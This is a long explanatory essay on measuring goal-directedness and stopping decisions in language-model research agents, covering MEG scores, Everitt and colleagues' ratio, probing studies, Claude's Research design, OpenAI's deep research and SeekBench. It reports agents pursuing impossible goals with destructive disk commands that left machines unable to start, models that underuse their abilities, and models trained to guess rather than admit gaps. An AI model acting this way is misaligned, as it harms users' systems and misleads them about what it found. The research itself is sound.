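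An assessor needs evidence, other than the stopping itself, that a system believes it has finished or can't continue. If stopping were enough to show this belief, every system that stops would satisfy the definition, including a loop that stops itself after three searches and guesses the rest.

To test whether a model keeps track of what it still has to find, an experimenter could delete a name from the transcript just before the model writes its answer and see whether it goes back to search for that body. If it does, something in the system is tracking what is missing, whether or not "belief" is the right word for it. Another test is to ask the model at several points which names it still lacks and compare its replies with what it does next. Researchers can also measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is without attributing any beliefs to it.

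Builders have an easier task than assessors, because they can decide which part of the system to treat as its beliefs. In the checklist loop, the harness could keep the run going until the record marks every body as either found, with a source, or unobtainable, with a reason. That would implement Cohen and Levesque's two exits, and anyone inspecting the record could see which one the system had taken for each body. The entries could still be wrong, and the model might still write a report that contradicts them.

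## Measuring how goal-directed a language model is

An observer can also infer a system's goal from what it does. If the checklist loop always searches next for a body whose chair it hasn't yet identified, the goal of finding all 20 chairs' names explains its searches well, whether or not anything inside the system compares its results with the request. Researchers have built several measures on this idea, and they require neither the tool loop in Willison's definition nor the evaluation of progress in NN/G's.

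### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone could predict the checklist loop's next search from the physics of its chips or from its code, but it is much easier to assume that the loop wants the missing names and will do whatever is likely to get them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and argues that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that, on this view, a reason for acting is the best explanation anyone could give of the action. The reason need not be a state inside the system, so an observer can attribute a goal without first finding the beliefs on which Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals depend.

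### Would the system act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes things that produce a good result by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profit does fit the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

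Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left if it is trying to get the cheese, but keep going right if it does so out of habit.

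A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

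Language models are harder to classify. Developers usually stop changing a model's internal settings before releasing it, but the model can still respond to changes it reads about. Suppose the search tool began to accept only a body's official abbreviation. The pipeline would make the same 20 searches and get 20 error messages, while the three loops could read the first error and switch to abbreviations. On a natural reading, the loops are therefore agents and the pipeline is not, as under Willison's definition. One could object that the loops still follow the same rule for turning transcripts into searches and that only the transcript has changed. The definition is unclear about whether that counts as adapting.

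A system can pass this test without keeping track of what remains. A loop could switch to abbreviations and still stop after three bodies.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They choose a possible goal and work out how a system pursuing it would act at each level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing:

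MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_U(D | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is the goal, written as a score for outcomes, and π is the system's actual policy. D is a decision, x is the information available for it, and n is the number of options. π_U is the predicted policy, and "max" means choosing the level of competence that gives the best prediction. The sum covers all the decisions, and E_π is the average over the system's behaviour.

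Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction of its behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from where the cheese is.

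The same calculation works for one choice in the search for the 20 chairs. After the first round, six names are missing. An observer guessing at random would give each body a 1 in 20 chance of being searched next. If the system always picks one of the six, with no preference among them, an observer predicting from the goal of finding the missing names would give each of those six a 1 in 6 chance. The score is log(1/6) − log(1/20), or about 1.20. If 14 names were missing, equally sensible behaviour would score 0.36, because a random choice would often land on a missing name anyway. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where the best possible policies scored lower for reaching the goal region when it was enlarged. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour provides of a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it.

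The measurement also depends on which goal the observer chooses to test. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Similarly, if a research system names a chair who stepped down in the spring, its behaviour may fit the goal "find a name for each body" better than "find the current chair". Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about. In the same way, no search can find the three unpublished names, so the score for finding them is zero whether the system tries 50 searches or none.

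Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that a utility function can summarise a system's choices without identifying what inside the system produces them. These objections matter less to a buyer, who mainly wants to predict what the product will do, than to someone who wants to know whether it will behave the same way on a new kind of request.

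### How much of its ability a model uses

A low score might only mean that a system lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from goal-directedness, which they define as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal. (Tom Everitt also co-wrote *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.) Their formula is:

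GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

R is performance on the task, and E is its average. The policy π is what the model actually does, and π₀ chooses at random. The maximum is over policies π_c with the model's level of capability. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose random searches would find 2 of the 20 names. When the user asks about one body at a time, the model finds 17. If the self-stopping loop reports 14 names on the full request, its score is (14 − 2) / (17 − 2) = 0.8.

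| System | Names found when asked one at a time | Names found on the full request | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 17 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Self-stopping loop that ends early | 17 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Checklist loop | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Checklist loop with a weaker model | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The pipeline and the self-stopping loop get the same score, even though the pipeline's harness never let the model continue and the loop's model stopped when it could have continued. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models only a simple loop of actions and replies.

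They used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
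- **Plan and execute:** also build those towers, although 20 per cent of actions turn into random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** do the same without being given the heights.

The researchers estimated each model's capabilities by testing the parts of each task separately. To test information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This showed how well the model would do on the whole task if it measured every block as carefully as it had measured one.

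Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. The main weakness was too little measurement. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. But in an information-gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each and built the best tower.

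Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but not as much as its abilities allowed.

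A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goal-directedness. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that a small Llama 3 model failed 20 to 100 per cent of combined problems, depending on the task, even when it could solve each step separately. Everitt and colleagues checked their own logs and found that the models nearly always identified how the steps fitted together, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Long transcripts didn't fully explain the low scores either, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps in one long conversation than when they did the whole task themselves. But developers may train models to be brief or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead.

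### Pursuing goals that cannot be reached

Useless effort doesn't lower the ratio. If the checklist loop found 17 names and then ran another 500 searches for the unpublished ones, it would still score 1, unless the researcher subtracted a penalty for searching from its performance.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied this opposite fault in nine models that operated a computer, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They call it blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. Across 90 tasks, the models showed it 80.8 per cent of the time on average. The average was highest on the 30 tasks with contradictory or impossible goals, at 87.4 per cent, with GPT-5 scoring 96.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4 scoring 70 per cent. When asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that was far too small, some agents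 failed in the ordinary interface and then tried sensitive commands that sometimes left the machine unable to start. In another task, agents scrolled through YouTube looking for a video uploaded 46 years ago, before the site existed.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how common it is in everyday use. Still, the results show that a system can pursue a goal very persistently without making the forecast it needs to stop. A model could measure too little on one task and persist too long on another, and a single score for goal-directedness wouldn't distinguish these faults. Both studies also tested models that are now several generations old, so newer ones may score quite differently.

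### Looking inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal activity. The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move one square at a time through 300 grids with varying numbers of walls. The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly. It chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

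The model always fetched the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way, but it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs without a door, where the key was useless.

The researchers then trained probes, small programs that estimate specific information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with about 70 per cent of squares correct, and estimated the distance left to the goal with an average error of about three steps. This distance information comes close to an internal record of progress. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a similar finding in mice, whose brains tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself.

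On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probes recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to determine how goal-directed a system is, because a system can pursue its goal sensibly while having a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the maps are imperfect evidence for it. Depending on the grid's size, between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map were right on the real grid, so the model was using information that the probes missed. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, its move didn't change in any of 456 attempts, although altering every layer at once always changed it.

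A research system can't see everything it might find, so its task is more like a grid with hidden squares. In early trials on such grids, even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked unnecessarily and moved toward dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning focused on its current position and neglected what it had already tried. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

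In a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction anyway. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through, and almost always before a decision appeared in the reasoning. If research systems behave similarly, a sentence such as "I have now checked every body" may appear in a trace after the model has decided to stop, so it would be weak evidence of why the model stopped.

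### A stored table of perfect responses

Suppose an engineer replaces the checklist loop's model with an enormous table. Each row pairs a possible transcript with the best next step, worked out in advance. The system looks up the current transcript, carries out the step and repeats. It makes the same searches as a perfect checklist loop and reports 17 names with three gaps, but it never compares anything with the goal while it runs.

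MacDermott and colleagues' score depends only on behaviour, so it would be the same for the table and the loop. Everitt and colleagues' ratio would be 1 for both, as long as the table also covered requests about single bodies. The result of Kenton and colleagues' test would depend on what the table contained. If the search tool began to require abbreviations, the table would respond well only if it had rows for the resulting error. Whoever filled in the table would have written different rows for a different tool, so the table and its author together would count as an agent.

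This is a problem for anyone who makes progress assessment part of the definition, because they have to say that the table isn't an agent even though a user couldn't tell it from the loop. They could reply that whoever wrote the table assessed progress in advance, much as Yao and colleagues did when they capped ReAct at seven rounds. But then the pipeline's programmer may have done some assessing too, and whether a system meets the requirement no longer depends much on the system itself.

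The table is less of a problem if good behaviour is only *evidence* of progress assessment. Even if each of the first 20 searches could only succeed or fail, there would be 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million. Real search results can contain any text, so nobody could fill in the whole table. When a system stops at sensible points on many unfamiliar requests, it is therefore much more likely that something inside it tracks what remains to be done. The inference is weaker for a small, published set of test questions, because a model could have memorised suitable responses.

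### A careful assessor without skill

The weaker model in the earlier table has the opposite problem. It keeps an accurate record and correctly identifies which names are missing and when it can't find any more, but it words its searches badly and finds only 8 names. It still scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' ratio because it uses all the ability it has.

A definition based on progress assessment would count this system as an agent and exclude the pipeline, which finds 14 names. That is consistent, since an agent can perform badly. The assessment gives the user good reason to trust the list of gaps, but little reason to expect a long list of names.

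Accurate assessment doesn't guarantee full effort either. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly noted in its trace that it should probably measure the blocks again, but its next step was to start building. Someone who read only that note might have concluded that the model was checking its progress carefully.

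## How Claude's Research feature decides that it has searched enough

In the experiments with blocks and grids, researchers could calculate the best possible result. Nobody can do that for an open question on the web, so a commercial research system has to judge when to stop or follow a prewritten rule. Claude's Research feature does both. Anthropic described how it works in June 2025 and published example prompts, so readers can often tell whether a decision comes from the model, the prompt or the harness. The system then ran on Claude 4 models, which are now several generations old, so the account is a better guide to the design than to how often the current version makes mistakes.

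### From request to report

Suppose a user asks Research to name the chairs of the 20 public bodies. Anthropic tested the feature with a similar request, to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

A lead agent thinks through the request, writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, each with search tools and its own context window. For example, it could assign five bodies to each of four subagents.

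The lead agent has to describe each task in detail, including its objective, answer format and limits. In early versions, it gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, so they couldn't easily notice the overlap.

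After each search result, a subagent considers how good the result is, what is still missing and how to word the next query. In *Anthropic*, a post about the system, Willison (2025) quotes the instruction behind this, which describes a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The "observing" step includes noting "what still needs to be gathered", so it also involves comparing what the subagent has found with its goal.

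The lead agent waits for the whole batch of subagents to finish and can't steer them while they run. If one subagent were assigned all three bodies that don't publish a name, it would have to decide alone when to stop searching, and the lead would do nothing until then.

The lead then combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can create more subagents or change its strategy. Otherwise the system leaves the research loop, and a citation agent searches the report and the documents for a source for each claim. Under Anthropic's example prompt, this agent may not change the text, so it can't correct the report or send the lead back to search. If the report took an outdated name from an old page, the citation agent could cite that page and make the mistake look well supported.

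| Step | Reading of progress assessment | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead plans and decides how many subagents to create | Forecast of the work needed | The model, using rules in the prompt |
| A subagent receives a search result | Observation | The harness |
| A subagent looks for gaps | Goal comparison, for its own task only | The model, as the prompt instructs |
| A subagent stops because more searching seems unlikely to help | Forecast | The model, as the prompt instructs |
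| The lead decides whether it needs more research | Goal comparison, plus a forecast if anything is missing | The model, as the prompt instructs |
| The citation agent adds sources | None | – |

The harness supplies only the weakest reading. It gives the lead the findings of each batch, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it checks the lead's decision to stop. The lead could write its report after one batch with 14 names, and the harness would treat the run as complete. Research therefore falls between the self-stopping loop and the checklist loop. It has a saved plan and an instruction to compare its results with that plan, but no mechanism that enforces the comparison.

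*VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research system with such a mechanism. Its planner ends the search by calling `finish()`, and the code rejects the call if any item in the plan has no finding. The planner must then either search for the missing items or remove those that the evidence shows to be irrelevant. This would prevent a report from silently omitting six bodies. However, the code checks only that a finding exists, so a finding that named last year's chair would pass. The three unpublished names are relevant but impossible to find, so neither option fits them well. The planner would have to record their absence as a finding or search until it reached the system's time limit.

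### Failures of the early versions

Anthropic lists several mistakes its early agents made. Some created 50 subagents for a simple query. Others searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or kept going when they already had enough results. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

These mistakes involve different senses of assessing progress. When the lead agent creates 50 subagents, it makes a bad forecast before it has seen any results. An agent that searches endlessly for a source may be comparing its results with the goal correctly, since the source is still missing. But it doesn't predict that further searching will fail, like the agents that scrolled through YouTube for a video older than the site. Continuing to search with sufficient results suggests that the agent failed to compare them with the goal, although it might have noticed that it had enough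 and searched anyway.

All three mistakes involve doing too much, but the system could also do too little. Vague instructions led subagents to leave gaps, and users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information". At first Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools. It could diagnose these cases only after it began recording full traces, which suggests that it is hard to tell from a finished report why the search ended.

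Anthropic doesn't report how common any of these mistakes were. It found some of them by watching agents work step by step in simulations, and it began its testing with about 20 queries. These methods were enough to show that the mistakes occurred and to notice large improvements, but not to estimate how often the mistakes happened.

### Effort rules in the prompt

Anthropic concluded that agents "struggle to judge appropriate effort" and wrote rules for the lead into its prompt:

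| Type of request | Subagents or agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 agent | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Depends on how the lead divides the work |

In the request for 20 chairs, the number of calls depends on how the lead categorizes the task. Each name is a simple fact, so the lead might use one agent with at most 10 calls. That agent couldn't search for each body separately, so it would need a page that listed many of the chairs. If the lead treated the request as a comparison, four subagents with 15 calls each would have 60 calls, or three per body, which would probably be enough to find all 17 available names. The lead chooses before the search begins and can create more subagents later, but only if it notices that its first estimate was too low.

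Under the example prompt for subagents, each subagent should also set itself a budget, from fewer than 5 calls for a simple task to 15 for a very difficult one. It should wrap up at around 15 calls, and according to the prompt, the system will end its run if it goes past 20. It should also stop when it gets "diminishing returns", meaning that new searches no longer turn up anything relevant, which makes Carver and Scheier's rate of progress a criterion for stopping.

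Two of the instructions can conflict. The subagent is supposed to make at least five distinct tool calls, but also to finish as soon as it has the necessary information. If the first search returned a page with all five names, the subagent would have to break one of these rules. If it followed the minimum, it would continue after finding sufficient results, which is one of the mistakes Anthropic was trying to prevent.

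A budget also makes it harder to tell why a subagent stopped. If it stops after 15 calls, it may have judged that more searching was useless, or it may have reached its limit. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested this with a source that kept failing. Agents that were told how many actions they had tended to stop at the limit regardless of the evidence. When the budget was doubled from 8 actions to 16, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source but succeeded no more often.

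Those experiments mainly used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the Claude models in Research, so the result may not carry over. But the same test would work on Research. If the subagents stopped at the same points with twice the budget, they would probably be responding to what they had found. If they always used the extra calls, the limit would mostly determine when they stopped.

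The rules are still a reasonable remedy. Someone who has watched many runs can predict how much effort a type of request needs, as Yao and colleagues did when they capped ReAct at seven rounds. Anthropic's rules are more flexible than that cap because they vary with the request and the lead can go beyond them if it finds a gap. But they make the system rely less on the model's own judgment of its progress, which the stricter definitions require.

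### Does judgment or effort do the work?

Anthropic reports that Research, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. The gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 points, for example. On the question about board members, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the correct answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one at a time and failed.

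The gain could come from better judgment, from the division of labour or simply from more searching. Anthropic leans toward the last explanation, that several agents help mostly because the system can then use enough tokens to solve the problem. In its data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

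Its main evidence is an analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of how well browsing agents locate hard-to-find information. Three factors explained 95 per cent of the variance in scores. Token use alone explained 80 per cent. The other two factors were the number of tool calls, which also measures effort, and the choice of model.

This doesn't show that progress assessment is unimportant. Suppose one version of the self-stopping loop never checks its list and stops after 20 searches with 14 names, while another checks, finds gaps, and continues to 60 searches and 17 names. Token use would predict their scores perfectly, even though the second version did better because it checked its progress. Raising the capped loop's limit from 25 calls to 60 could produce the same pattern without any checking. BrowseComp also favours persistence because its questions have answers, so an agent gains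 nothing there from recognising that a name is unobtainable.

Anthropic found that upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. A better model might waste fewer searches or be better at deciding when to continue, but the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

Comparisons that hold effort constant are more informative. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with several multi-agent designs, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, the single model matched or beat the others at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it answered 39.0 per cent correctly on average, compared with 37.6 per cent for the main multi-agent design.

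Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything a single agent has in its context, and M is the set of messages that agents pass to each other, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages that agents derive from C can't contain more information about the answer than C itself, and a summary may lose some.

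The argument applies only partly to Research. The models in this experiment had to reason about a question in one pass, without searching. In Research, the subagents fetch pages that the lead has never seen, so their messages aren't derived from the lead's context. A single agent could fetch the same pages, but they might not fit in its context window, or it might use them badly. Tran and Kiela accept that several agents can become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context.

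*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested work closer to what Research does. It compared single agents and teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, with the same maximum total number of rounds. Teams of agents that worked independently did 35 per cent worse than a single agent, while teams with more structured coordination did modestly better. On a test of financial analysis, every type of team beat the single agent by 57 to 81 per cent.

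Independent agents with the same allowance did much worse, so effort can't be the whole explanation, at least on search tasks. Coordination seems to matter, but it includes dividing up the work and combining the results as well as checking what is missing. None of these comparisons isolated the lead's judgment, which would require running Research twice with the same number of tokens, once with the lead deciding whether to continue and once with a fixed number of batches.

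### Fixed pipelines and a model trained to browse

Anthropic contrasts Research with static retrieval, in which a program fetches the passages most similar to the user's question and a model writes an answer from them. For the 20 chairs, the model would have only those passages and could not search for any chairs missing from them. Static retrieval involves even less progress assessment than the pipeline, which at least searches for each body.

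Fixed research pipelines are more elaborate. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM. The system uses existing Wikipedia articles on similar topics to choose up to five perspectives for a new article, such as an event planner's for an article on an opening ceremony, and adds another that covers basic facts. For each perspective, one model plays a writer who asks questions and another plays an expert who answers them from web searches. STORM then drafts an outline and writes the article section by section.

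Each conversation lasts at most five rounds, so STORM asks up to 30 questions on any topic. The prompt lets the writer end a conversation early by thanking the expert when it has no more questions, but this stopping decision applies to one perspective, not the whole article. STORM does not go back to search if the outline has a gap. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which compared STORM with other research systems, also fixed the maximum in advance, at three perspectives, three rounds and up to three searches per round.

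STORM's results suggest that observation is useful even without a check on the whole task. Shao and colleagues measured what share of the people, places and other named things in the headings of human-written articles also appeared in STORM's outlines. With GPT-3.5, it was 40.5 per cent, and it fell to 32.0 per cent when they removed the conversations.

OpenAI took a different approach with deep research, which it launched in ChatGPT in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks taught the model to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when necessary. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that another model graded the responses, using known answers for some tasks and lists of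 criteria for more open-ended ones.

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, two leaders of the project, discussed the difference in the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously built agents as graphs, in which a person defines the overall sequence of steps and a model makes decisions at certain points. He found that this worked for prototypes but soon failed in practice because nobody could anticipate every situation. In deep research, he said, the model relates what it has read to the request and then chooses the next search to get closer to the answer. When an interviewer asked whether this removed the need for a graph, Fulford replied, "It's all driven by the model itself." She still thought a graph made sense for a specific and predictable workflow. Searching once for each of 20 bodies would be such a workflow if one search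 per body was usually enough.

This kind of training can teach a model when to stop without anyone writing an effort rule. If a report missing six names scores worse than one missing three, training rewards the model for continuing to search. But Tobin also said that "you get what you optimize for". If a grader gave no credit for admitting that a name is missing, the model would learn to guess.

There is some indirect evidence of a problem like this. OpenAI tested the deep research model on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The model chose the correct answer 95 per cent of the time when the question had a clear one. On ambiguous questions, where the correct answer was "unknown", it was right only 63 per cent of the time, because it was reluctant to choose that option. This wasn't a test of searching, and an earlier OpenAI model behaved similarly, so browsing training may not be the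 cause. But OpenAI also acknowledged at launch that deep research often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

OpenAI also found that the model's pass rate on a set of expert-level tasks rose when it allowed more tool calls. Although the model had learned its own strategy, it still worked under a limit set by OpenAI.

Outsiders can inspect Anthropic's approach more easily than deep research, because the effort rules and the instruction to look for gaps are in prompts that anyone can read. Training must also affect how well Claude follows those prompts. In deep research, much of the equivalent knowledge is in the model's weights, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour.

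### Planning and stopping in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI moved deep research from its o3 and o4-mini models to GPT-5.2, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. Users could now follow a run in real time and interrupt it with questions or new sources. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late 2026, says that ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the search starts. In the autumn, OpenAI extended deep research to Codex and ChatGPT Work, where users can also steer it as it runs (OpenAI, 2026).

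These changes let the user help assess progress. Someone who sees 17 names and three failed searches can tell the system to stop looking. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, this makes an open-minded agent possible, because success can stop being a goal while the search is still going on. The results can also be compared with the plan. However, OpenAI presents the plan as a way to keep the report in line with what the user wants, and doesn't describe any check that every item is complete. If the user steps away, as OpenAI's launch post suggested, the system still decides when to stop.

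### Which definitions Research meets

Research clearly meets Willison's definition because the lead agent and each subagent use tools in a loop. A run with four subagents therefore contains at least five agents. The citation agent may not be one, despite its name, because Anthropic doesn't describe it as choosing its own steps. The system as a whole also works independently for a user, as OpenAI's definition requires. Bent would probably exclude it, like the four test systems, because searching and reporting don't persistently change anything outside the system.

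Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal doesn't fit a Research subagent well, because the subagent may stop without believing that success is impossible. It may stop when new searches are finding less, even if it expects that another 50 would find one more name. This is sensible because every search costs money. The subagent's goal could still count as persistent if part of the reason for searching were that it is worth the cost, but then the subagent would have to judge cost as well as progress.

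Whether Research meets NN/G's definition depends on what evaluating progress means. If it only means observing results, Research meets the definition. If it means comparing them with the goal, a supporter could point out that Anthropic tells both the lead and the subagents to look for what is missing, and has the lead explicitly decide whether to continue. A sceptic could reply that an instruction doesn't guarantee the comparison, and that the run might end for another reason, such as a budget. Both would agree that Research chooses its own searches and responds to what it finds, and would disagree only about what happens when the lead decides that it has enough. The lead's written reasoning would help to settle this for a particular run, but it is imperfect evidence, since Okcu and colleagues found that a smaller model's choice was often settled before it appeared in its written reasoning.

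## Whether search agents stop at the right point

Anthropic tells the agents in its Research feature to look for gaps in what they have found, but an agent can do this and still misjudge whether it has enough information. To measure how often that happens, researchers need a standard for "enough" that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment.

SeekBench, a set of labelled traces released in September 2025, supplies one. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, the paper describing it, was presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Experts labelled more than 1,800 steps across 190 traces. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then applied the same labels to 28,493 traces. It agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

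All six agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters. One used it unchanged, one also had a few worked examples in its prompt, and four used versions that developers had trained with reinforcement learning to search. The questions came from seven public sets. Three consist mostly of questions about a single fact, and four consist of questions that require the agent to combine several facts. The researchers removed questions that agents could answer without searching.

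### A score for the evidence

SeekBench labels a search result *sufficient* if it probably contains the answer to the query, and *clear* if it doesn't mix up several possible subjects. The evidence state E is the number of these tests the result passes, from 0 to 2. The ideal policy is to answer when E is 2 and keep searching otherwise.

Suppose an agent is looking for the chair of one public body. Its first search returns a page that confuses two bodies and names neither chair (E = 0). The second returns a clear history of the right body, but without the chair's name (E = 1). The third returns the current board page (E = 2), so the agent should now answer. SeekBench measures departures from the ideal as a calibration error:

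CE = Σ P(E = k) × | P(answer | E = k) − π*(k) |

The sum covers k = 0, 1 and 2. P(E = k) is the share of the agent's steps spent in state k, and π*(k) is 1 when k is 2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that answers after the third search has an error of 0. If it answers after the second, the error is 0.5, because it spent half its steps in state 1 and shouldn't have answered there. If it runs a fourth search, finds another good page and then answers, the error is 0.25.

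Real traces are harder to score, because an assessor can misjudge whether evidence is sufficient just as an agent can. One question asked who won "the first celebrity big brother on channel 5". An agent found a page saying that the comedian Jack Dee won the first series in March 2001. The SeekBench researchers treated this as conclusive, but the agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant. It searched again and eventually answered "Jack Dee". The researchers present this as a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, but the answer was wrong. The 2001 series was on the BBC and Channel 4, and the programme moved to Channel 5 in 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. The agent was right to doubt the evidence, and its mistake was to drop the doubt.

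Under the labelling prompt, a result is also judged on whether it answers *the search query*, which may be only part of the user's request. A page naming the first of the 20 chairs could score 2 even though the agent still has 19 names to find. SeekBench is therefore better at testing whether an agent has support for one fact than whether it has finished a long list.

### How often the agents answered too early

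| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
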